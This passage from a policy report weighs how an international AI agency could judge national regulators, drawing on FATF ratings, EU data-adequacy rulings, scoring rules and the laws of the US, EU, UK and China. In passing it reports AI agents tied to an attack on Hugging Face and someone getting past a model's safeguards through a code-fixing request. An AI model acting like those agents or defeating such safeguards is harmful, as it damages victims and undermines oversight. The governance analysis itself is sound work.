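Together, the seven countries received favourable ratings on 93 per cent of the technical questions and 56 per cent of the outcomes. The gap is smaller than in the older data but still large, even though the rating scale is, if anything, more lenient for outcomes. An outcome can be rated "substantial" when it needs moderate improvements, while a technical question can be rated "largely compliant" only if its shortcomings are minor.

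The comparison between Austria and Latvia is the most useful one for an AI agency. They have the same number of favourable technical ratings, so an examiner who read only their laws would have thought them about equally good, but Latvia did well on ten outcomes and Austria on three. Serbia also had much better results than Austria, despite weaker laws. Seven countries are too few to say how common such mismatches between laws and results are, but Kateryna Boguslavska of the Basel AML Index, which ranks countries by money-laundering risk, told Investment Officer that the gap between compliance and effectiveness appears globally.

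Even a capable regulator can have trouble proving its results. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) describes a competent and coordinated regime that still needs to get better at producing "demonstrable and consistent" results.

### "Essentially equivalent" in European data law

The European Union has assessed other countries' data protection rules for decades. EU law restricts the export of personal data, but companies may send it freely to a country that the European Commission has found to offer "adequate" protection. Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation lists what the Commission must examine, including the country's laws on government access to data, the independence of its regulator and the remedies available to individuals. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years.

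The hardest case has been the United States, which has no general federal privacy law comparable to the EU's. In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, under which American companies certified that they followed certain privacy principles. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook transferring his data to the United States. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the Commission's decision on 6 October 2015.

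The judges interpreted "adequate" as "essentially equivalent". They held that a foreign country may protect data by different means from the EU's, as long as those means are effective in practice. Safe Harbour failed partly because its principles bound companies but not the American government. The Commission had also approved it without finding that American law limited the government's access to the data or gave Europeans a remedy in court.

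The 2016 replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The Court struck it down too, on 16 July 2020. It found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was neither independent of the executive nor able to bind the intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 companies had relied on Privacy Shield, and the Court gave them no grace period.

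President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that restricted surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court. The Commission approved this third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice that autumn.

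The General Court assessed American law as it stood when the Commission made its decision. In January 2025, after that decision but before the ruling, the Trump administration removed three members of the board that reviews how American surveillance affects privacy, leaving it without a quorum. The Commission can suspend or repeal its decision if protection declines, but the ruling did not settle whether it should have done so. An AI treaty should therefore specify who must reopen a finding of equivalence when a government weakens its regulator, and how quickly.

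The Court of Justice held that strong consumer protection in American law could not make up for unrestricted surveillance, and that the lack of a legal remedy was enough to defeat the whole arrangement. An AI agency might apply the same reasoning to a state with excellent civilian licensing whose security service could informally exempt any project.

### Five outcome tests for frontier AI

FATF based its outcomes on long experience of financial crime. An AI agency would have to start with tests narrow enough to check, and accept that they cover only part of what it cares about. The draft tests below could apply to Varland's data-centre approvals as well as to an ordinary licensing law, if "licence" includes any permission required before a run starts.

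| Outcome | Evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No run above the threshold started without a licence | Data centres' chip and electricity records, compared with the register of licences; compute estimates for released models | The developer trained the model abroad or split the run |
| The authority found the serious faults in applications | A second team's review of a sample of files; trial applications with deliberate faults | Developers withdrew their worst applications before a decision |
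| Every order to stop a run took effect within four hours | Power and network logs from real orders and unannounced drills | The authority held its drills only at cooperative sites |
| Developers reported serious incidents to the authority within 24 hours | The authority's log, compared with reports from victims, journalists and other governments | Nobody outside the company noticed the incident |
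| Safeguards required by the licence still worked six months after release | Independent attempts to defeat them on the live service | Real attackers were more skilled or more patient than the testers |

The time limits are only suggestions. Four hours would be more than enough for an operator that can cut the power. A developer could report an incident within 24 hours but may need longer to understand what happened.

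Examiners can check for unlicensed training runs using several independent records. If a developer publishes a released model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, examiners can roughly estimate the compute used. They can then ask for the licence and for the records of the data centre that supplied the chips. But many developers keep the size and amount of text secret, so examiners would often have to rely on the data centre's records alone.

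Finding no violations in a small sample is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose examiners choose 30 monthly records at random from Varland's data centres and find no unlicensed run. If one record in ten concealed such a run, the chance of finding none would be only 4 per cent (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), but if one in a hundred did, it would be 74 per cent. Because a single secret run could matter a great deal and Varland has only two large data centres, the examiners should check every month at both instead of sampling.

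To judge a country's incident reporting, the agency can check who told the national authority about incidents. In the Hugging Face case, the victim made the attack public before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. If a national authority regularly learned of incidents from the news, its reporting rule would not be working, whatever the statute required.

A new authority would have no results yet on most of these tests. Drills and trial applications can provide some of the missing evidence. For example, the agency could ask a willing developer to submit a plan that understated the model's expected abilities, and see whether the authority noticed. Only a few senior officials should know about the trial, or the authority might give that application unusual attention.

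### When a good average hides a bad failure

The examiners still have to turn their findings into a decision. Suppose the agency scores applicants on eight criteria: legal powers, licensing procedure, staff, budget, inspection, protection of secrets, incident response and enforcement. State A scores 90 per cent on the first seven and 20 per cent on enforcement. State B scores 65 per cent on all eight. State A's average is

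(7 × 90 + 20) ÷ 8 = 81.25 per cent,

and State B's is 65 per cent. If the agency admits states with an average of at least 70 per cent, only State A gets in. If it requires at least 60 per cent on every criterion, only State B does.

The first result would change only if enforcement had much more weight. If enforcement has weight *w* and the other criteria share the rest, State A's average is 90 − 70*w*, which falls below 70 only when *w* exceeds about 29 per cent. That is more than twice enforcement's weight when all eight criteria count equally.

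A national system that is mediocre at everything can be as bad as one with a single severe failure. State A looks worse than State B because its inspectors find violations and then almost nothing happens, so developers learn that they can ignore the rules. But suppose each score is the chance that that part of the system works when needed. If the authority has to detect a violation, prove it and then punish it, State A succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, of the time, and State B succeeds 0.65³, or 27 per cent. If there are two more steps, on which State A scores 0.9 and State B 0.65, State A succeeds 13 per cent of the time and State B 12 per cent. Audit scores are not probabilities, so these figures are only illustrative.

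Requiring a minimum score on every criterion also makes the result sensitive to examiners' errors. Suppose their scores typically miss the true figure by about five points (a standard deviation of five), and the errors are independent. State B, with a true score of 65 on each criterion, has about a 16 per cent chance of scoring below 60 on any one of them. Its chance of scoring below 60 on at least one of the eight is 75 per cent, so the agency would usually refuse a state that the rule was meant to admit. The average is much more stable, since most of the errors cancel out.

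Wrongly admitting State A seems more dangerous than wrongly refusing State B if State A has a frontier developer or large data centres. Other states would sell it chips and trust its licences, and the agency would find it politically difficult to withdraw the certificate later. A refusal is easier to correct, because State B can apply again next year. But State B's government has apparently made an honest effort, and if the agency turns it away, it may stop trying or look for chips and partners elsewhere. If neither state could host a large training run, the two mistakes would differ little in safety, and State B's resentment might matter more.

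A sensible rule would set minimums only for the few things nothing else can replace, such as the legal power to stop a run and the record of enforcement. The agency should put most of its effort into measuring these accurately and use an average for the rest. With a 60 per cent minimum on those two criteria and a required average of 60 per cent overall, State B would usually get in and State A would not, though State A would know exactly what to fix.

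### The tiered assessment of November 2026

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) scores countries without using averages. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. The countries include the United States, China, Britain, France and India. For each one, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no factual questions, grouped under 22 indicators, and then placed the country in a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D.

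The tiers depend on particular combinations of facts. Indicator 2.4, on control over deployment, is the closest to the entry condition. To reach tier S, a country needs five things: a requirement for approval, licensing or filing before deployment; compulsory measures to reduce risk; published descriptions of access controls; arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system; and a case since 2024 in which the authorities suspended, withdrew or restricted one. A country with the first four but no such case cannot reach even tier A. More laws would not make up for the missing case, much as a better statute could not get State A past a minimum for enforcement.

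Only 5 of the 24 countries reached tier S or A on this indicator, compared with 16 for setting and updating technical standards. The top two tiers made up 51 per cent of all ratings for institutions and organisation, 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation, and 27 per cent for accountability, which includes legal responsibility and supply chains. Governments seem to have found it easier to create AI bodies than to control AI systems, as one might expect from experience in aviation and finance.

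The criteria would need major changes before an agency could use them for admission. Indicator 2.4 counts approval, licensing and filing as the same thing, so it doesn't distinguish a licence from a notification. A country can reach tier A without any of the three if it has compulsory risk measures, a power to suspend systems, at least one case of using that power, and companies that publish their safety tests. None of the 130 questions covers whether developers need a licence for a training run.

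Some tiers also depend on things that governments do not control. A country can reach tier C on indicator 2.4 simply because a domestic company has published a description of its model's access controls. A country where no regulator has yet had reason to suspend anything cannot rise above tier B. This limit reasonably discounts laws that have never been used, but it would penalise Varland, whose one developer has given the regulator no reason to act. An agency could accept a successful drill in place of a real suspension.

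The researchers also rely on public sources, so "No" means only that they found no evidence, and the World Internet Conference warns that the arrangement in question may still exist. Countries that publish more will tend to do better, and a confidential order to stop a dangerous run would earn no credit. This approach is harder to defend than FATF's rule about missing evidence, because FATF's assessors visit the country and give its officials a chance to produce the files.

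The World Internet Conference publishes no overall scores and does not want readers to treat the results as a ranking. This avoids hiding a bad failure behind a good average, but the agency would have to admit or refuse each applicant, so it would need to choose which indicators a state must pass, and at what tier. It could borrow the idea of publishing the exact conditions in advance, so that an applicant could work out its own result and outsiders could check it.

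### Who should decide

The tiered assessment also shows how hard it is to find a neutral judge. Its leaders are Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the blueprint by Trager and colleagues. But the writing group comes from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. An American government that disliked its rating could cite these ties as grounds for objecting, although they do not show that the ratings are biased, and the published criteria make bias easier to detect.

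An agency could use its own staff, as ICAO does for its audits. Permanent examiners see many countries and can apply the same standard to all of them. Without good pay and long contracts, they will hope to work next for the governments they examine. The states that fund most of the agency's budget would also put pressure on them.

FATF relies mainly on peer review. Experts from other countries write the evaluation, although the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank sometimes does so instead, and the member governments then adopt the report together. They adopted the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore at FATF's February meeting in Mexico City (FATF, 2026). Peers know the work from experience, and a government may take criticism more seriously from other regulators than from officials at an agency's headquarters. But peers may also be lenient with each other in the hope of getting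 the same treatment in return.

It is also hard to keep different assessment teams consistent. MONEYVAL, a Council of Europe committee that uses FATF's method, gave Latvia and Serbia favourable ratings on 17 of 22 outcomes (77 per cent). FATF, alone or with its Asia-Pacific partner, gave the other five countries in the table favourable ratings on 26 of 55 (47 per cent). Latvia and Serbia may have better systems, or MONEYVAL's assessors may be more lenient, but two countries are too few to tell. An AI agency could test its examiners by giving two teams the same files and comparing their scores before using either team's results.

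Alternatively, a leading state could judge the others by itself, as the American aviation regulator does for countries whose airlines fly to the United States. This requires no treaty, and a state that controls access to chips or a large market can enforce its decision immediately. But it would be a poor way to decide who may join an international body. Few governments would believe that the United States or China was judging the other's regulator on safety alone, and no one would assess the judging state's own system.

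The European data cases suggest that a single powerful assessor can also be too lenient. The Commission approved American data-protection arrangements in 2000 and 2016, when transatlantic trade depended on them, and the Court found both decisions unlawful. The errors came to light because an ordinary person could complain and an independent court could overrule the Commission. Member governments had little reason to bring such a case. An AI treaty could give recognised researchers and civil-society groups a similar right to challenge a certificate.

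Admission would probably work best if permanent staff gathered the evidence and proposed a score, with a few experienced regulators from other states on each team. A board would then decide, giving reasons if it departed from the proposal, and an independent panel would hear appeals. Trager and colleagues would also put technical experts and civil society on their organisation's board, partly to stop states from using it for political ends. Applicants and their close rivals should not vote. Because so few states are at the frontier, it may be hard to find enough experts with no stake in the result.

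### Examining a regulator without learning its secrets

Any of these judges would need evidence, and some of that evidence would help a rival build a better model. The firewall that Trager and colleagues propose would keep it from the agency, but would also make the authority's judgement hard to check.

The tests differ in how much sensitive information they reveal. An examiner needs a timestamp and a graph of electricity use to find out whether a stop order worked. Checking for unlicensed runs requires chip counts and dates, which are commercially sensitive but reveal little about how to train a model. Incident reports are riskier because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired. Files that show why the authority approved a run reveal the most, since they may describe the training method, the data and the results of dangerous-capability tests.

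The agency could let examiners read such files only in a secure room on the authority's premises, with no copies and no devices of their own. They would leave with answers to questions agreed in advance, such as whether the developer had tested for help with biological weapons and whether the authority had repeated the test. A second official would check the answers for accidental disclosures before the examiners left. The host government must not be able to use this check to remove criticism, so any dispute should go to a named member of the agency's staff with the right clearance.

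Even with these precautions, a skilled engineer might remember the one idea that made a training method work, while a less skilled one might not understand the file well enough to judge it. Choosing examiners from countries without frontier developers would reduce the direct conflict of interest, but not the chance that someone would pay them for the information. The agency could instead ask the national authority for a short list of cleared foreign experts and choose among them at random, though a government with something to hide would leave the most thorough experts off the list.

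Examiners can use a cryptographic hash function to detect whether the authority has rewritten its files before a visit. The function turns a document into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one word produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the document from its hash. On the day it decided an application, Varland's authority would send the agency the hash of the complete file. When examiners arrived two years later, they would compute the hash again and compare the two. The authority could no longer invent a careful review after something had gone wrong without being detected, though the original file might still be dishonest.

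The World Internet Conference also suggests exploring hardware attestation and privacy-preserving audits. With hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed record of its work, such as how long it ran or which approved software it used. The examiner could then check a claim about compute without seeing the model. Replacing existing chips with ones that could do this reliably would take years, and governments would have to trust the manufacturer that built the feature.

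These methods work best for checking whether something happened. They work much less well for judging whether the authority was right to approve a particular model, because an examiner would have to understand the model and the tests. For the first few years, the agency might have to base its findings mainly on coverage, speed, enforcement and drills, and have only limited confidence in its view of the authority's technical judgement. To be more certain, it would need the leading states to let a few foreign experts read the files those states most want to protect.

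## Testing the condition on the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and China

The United States and China have most of the world's frontier developers, the EU has the most detailed AI law, and the United Kingdom has one of the most experienced public testing bodies. An agency without any of them would have little value. But under their laws as of December 2026, none of the four would meet the entry condition, because none requires a licence before a large training run.

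The training run that Varland's developer planned earlier needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about ten weeks on 50,000 chips. If an examiner asked the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and China how each would deal with this run, they would give roughly these answers.

| Question | United States | EU | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a licence needed before the run? | No | No, but the developer must notify the Commission if it will market the model in the EU | No | No, though some research needs an ethics review |
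| Which body decides? | None for training; the NSA's director decides which models the voluntary review covers | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | None; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | The Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
| Can it stop the run? | No clear power | No explicit power; it can restrict or recall a model | No | No power written for the purpose |
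| Does it publish criteria? | No; the review framework is confidential | Yes for thresholds and duties, but not for how much risk is acceptable | Test methods and results, but no pass mark | Yes, mostly about content |
| Has it refused or penalised anyone? | It suspended access to two released models in June 2026 | Requests for information, but no reported fine | It has no power to | Yes, services offered to the public |

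### The American review and the June order

President Trump set out the American position on licensing in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026. Under section 3(c), nothing in the part on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

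The order provides for a voluntary framework instead. A developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the review. The NSA also has an interest in good hacking tools, so a rule separating the regulator from users of the technology would probably disqualify the agency from this role.

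The framework was finished by its deadline of 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials would not comment on plans to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

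The government can still take a model off the market, as it did ten days after the order, when a directive made Anthropic switch off two models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the directive relied on export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners. Here they covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, a task it said other public models could also do. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

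Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concludes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the June order had in fact created involuntary licensing. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few American companies, apparently at the government's request. Ball mainly objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, so every request would be refused. De Mooy (2026) argues similarly in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the order specifies "up to thirty days" without defining when that period starts or what happens when it ends. She wants release to be the default once it ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

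Ball's argument is fairly convincing for model releases, because a developer that expects an export order if it goes ahead will wait for approval. But neither intervention affected a training run. An export order might slow training by excluding foreign engineers, though the developer could continue with American staff. An examiner could also hardly give the United States credit for a licensing system that has secret criteria and was set up under an order that doesn't authorise licensing.

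De Mooy's default would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would create a different problem for the agency by turning the review into a notification with a waiting period, much like the one under American drug law before 1962. A treaty that required a real licence would have to protect developers another way, for example by letting them ask a court to order a decision.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: the companies will monitor their models during training as well as deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and a company that broke its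 promise would face no legal penalty. The administration has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days from early October, or until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### What the American states require

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would cover the example run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which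 takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as transparency measures.

Officials learn a good deal about developers through these laws, but none of the laws requires permission to train or release a model. California might not learn about a particular training run until the developer published its release report. The state's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the $2 billion that an illegal run might earn in the earlier example.

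An American state cannot sign a treaty by itself, so the agency would have to treat California's law as part of the national system. It would then have to consider what happens to developers elsewhere in the country and how long the state laws will last, since Congress may replace them.

### Rival plans for an American regulator

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, but not the companies themselves (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For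 AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

That order would give the United States the power to stop a run, which it now lacks. This would fall short of licensing, because the secretary could pause a run only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill may also change. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the original would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so Democrats would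 need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

Two bolder plans come closer to the entry condition. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would make developers submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more and a new authority would approve the rest. The charter would be a true licence for the firm, similar to the second of Trager's three licences, although Jayapal has published only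 a framework and does not define "AI company". Congress would also be an odd licensing body, because it has no inspectors and companies could lobby the members who vote on their charters.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block or recall unsafe models. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes a "standards body" that the industry would fund and the government would back, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

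| | Amodei's plan | Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | A standards body with a mostly independent board of technical experts |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Any frontier-class model, whatever its origin; start-ups and academic systems are exempt |
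| Legal force | Mandatory testing, with fines and bans on deployment | Voluntary at first, then a pass required for the US market |
| Licence for training | None | None |

The comparison with the FAA suggests stricter rules than Anthropic recommends. Anthropic's (2026) framework offers lawmakers several options for blocking models. Under one, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. Under another, the agency would have to go to court for every remedy. These limits would have prevented something like the June directive, but an agency could hardly license models without using its own judgement.

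Anthropic's two-part test would also miss a new company that had little revenue and spent $900 million a year on research, even though it could carry out the example run. The exemption avoids burdening small firms, but an entry condition aimed at dangerous models would have to close that gap. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

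FINRA is a useful precedent for licensing, even though it is a private body. Most American stockbrokers have to belong to it to deal with the public, and it can expel them, so it effectively controls a licence. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can overturn its penalties. If Congress made passing Hassabis's tests compulsory and gave a public agency similar control over the body that runs them, the international agency's examiners might accept the two bodies together as a national authority for release. The examiners would still have to ask about training runs, which his plan does not cover, and about funding, since the few companies under review would pay for the reviewer.

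TechCentral raises the question of how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models, which is a problem for both plans. Such a body could keep a Chinese company's service out of the US market, but not weights the company had published.

### Notification and fines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The example run would cross the line on the sixth day:

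10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

A developer that has planned a ten-week run knows this well before the sixth day, so the Commission may hear about the run before it starts. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

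The AI Office used its powers within a month, although its first steps were mild. It sent formal requests for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

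The agency would face two difficulties in accepting this as equivalent to licensing. First, the Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act would therefore not cover a model that a company trained in France but used only in its own laboratory or sold only in America. Second, the AI Office's powers over models mostly concern the finished product. Article 93 lets the Commission demand that a developer take measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A lawyer might argue that such measures could include halting a training run, but the Act does not list this.

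The fines are also too small to replace a licence. Deterring the unlicensed run in the earlier example would take a fine above $8 billion. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed that only for a company with annual sales of more than $267 billion. The threat of losing the European market is a stronger deterrent, but it matters less to a company that wants the model for its own research.

The EU could close much of this gap by borrowing a procedure from its merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million, largely for taking control of a Portuguese operator too early. A similar waiting period for training runs would turn the AI Act's notification into something close to a licence. The EU would need to leave out the merger rule that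 treats a deal as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. It would also have to apply the duty to notify and wait to every large run in the EU, whatever the developer planned to do with the model.

So the EU does not qualify, but it has the least to add of the four. Its thresholds are public, its authority has a legal basis and developers can challenge its decisions in court. It is harder to predict whether the AI Office will use its strongest powers. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a €890 million fine on Google under a different law. She also quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape the years that follow.

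### One regulator for 27 countries

EU member states do not regulate frontier models themselves. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities. If each applicant needed its own licensing authority, France and Germany would have to duplicate the Commission's AI Office or stay outside the agency.

Letting a regional regulator qualify on behalf of its members makes more sense. Small countries would need less money and fewer experts, who are scarce, and developers would deal with one authority. Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent. Inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, work alongside IAEA inspectors in member states without nuclear weapons, under an agreement in force since 1977.

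But some powers would stay with the national governments. The AI Act excludes military and national-security systems, so the AI Office would have no authority over a model that the French army was training. Criminal prosecution is also a national matter. The agency would therefore have to certify the AI Office for civilian models and ask each member state a shorter list of questions: whether its courts would help inspectors enter a data centre, whether it could prosecute a developer for deliberate evasion, and who oversaw its secret projects. If Hungary failed, the EU's certificate could exclude training runs there and still cover the other member states.

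The treaty should also prevent the EU from gaining influence through its 27 member states, which share one regulator and could outvote everyone else on how to judge it. The EU has joined some organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, alongside its members, but there either the EU casts all their votes or they vote separately, never both. For decisions on certificates, one vote for each certified regulator would be fairer. EU member states might resist, since they would give up 26 votes.

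The AI Office also belongs to the Commission department that funds and promotes European AI, so a rule like the one in the Convention on Nuclear Safety would require separating it from that work.

### Britain has testers but no law

The United Kingdom is almost the opposite case. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, and companies invite it to examine new models before release. Anthropic's June statement lists it among the testers that together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Few national authorities could match its staff, and it publishes much of its research.

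The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal powers. It cannot make a developer submit a model, delay a release or stop a training run, and a company that disliked its findings could ignore them. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

The British testers need the developer's permission to access a model. Since June 2026 it has been clear that they also need the US government's permission, because a directive covering every foreign national "inside or outside the United States" would, as worded, exclude them. A national authority would have trouble supervising a model after release if a foreign government could end its access by letter at any time.

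Britain might do well under a scoring system based on averages because it would earn high marks for expertise, but it would fail if the system set a minimum for the power to stop a training run. Its problem is easier to fix than most. A government with a majority could pass a licensing act within a year or so and give the powers to a new regulator, with the institute as its technical adviser. British law already contains a comparable power over company takeovers. Since 2022, buyers have needed approval before acquiring certain businesses in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, and a deal completed without approval is void.

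### What Chinese filing covers

China regulates generative AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration announced that 302 generative services had completed a filing by the end of 2024.

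For public release, Chinese filing works much like a licence, although the word suggests only notification. In practice, the regulator reviews and tests a model before completing its filing, and local regulators have ordered providers that launched without one to stop. The United States also used a term that understated its control, since it called its review voluntary and then blocked a model.

China's criteria are public and unusually specific. Official guidance from 2024 lists 31 safety risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The guidance also mentions longer-term dangers, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them. A model could therefore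 satisfy the Chinese regulator and still have the abilities the agency was set up to control.

The measures require providers to use lawful training data, and the guidance requires checks on samples of it. But the measures do not address the size of the training run or the precautions during it. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The developer could finish the example run in Hangzhou and use the model internally for months without any duty to file. Publishing the weights for foreign users also seems to fall outside the measures if the developer offers no public service in China. This matters because leading Chinese developers favour open release. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access.

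China's system of ethics reviews for science, in force since December 2023, may be an exception. Its list of high-risk research includes developing algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. Before work on such a project starts, an ethics committee must approve it and outside experts must then review it again. Some frontier training runs might fit these descriptions.

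On paper, China comes closest of the four to requiring approval before development. But the developer's own institution usually runs the first committee. Review also depends on the project's purpose rather than its compute, and a company can describe the purpose of a general-purpose model in many ways. An examiner would want to see files from frontier training runs before giving China much credit. If those files existed, China might be able to meet the condition by adding a compute threshold and a national reviewer to its existing procedure.

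### If no founder qualifies

States would have to found the agency, fund it and approve its first standards, but no leading state could meet the condition that later members would face. The founders could exempt themselves, weaken the condition until they meet it, or wait until some of them have changed their laws.

Exempting some states is the quickest way to start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly put states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 in a separate class. It brought almost every other country under inspection, a large achievement. But India objected to the two classes and never joined. The five privileged states also still have their weapons, despite promising in Article VI to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

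Trade offers a milder example. The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947 had to apply many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. The arrangement was meant to be provisional, but it lasted until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, and even then the United States kept an exemption for its coastal shipping law. Later applicants did not have this freedom. China negotiated for 15 years before joining the WTO in 2001.

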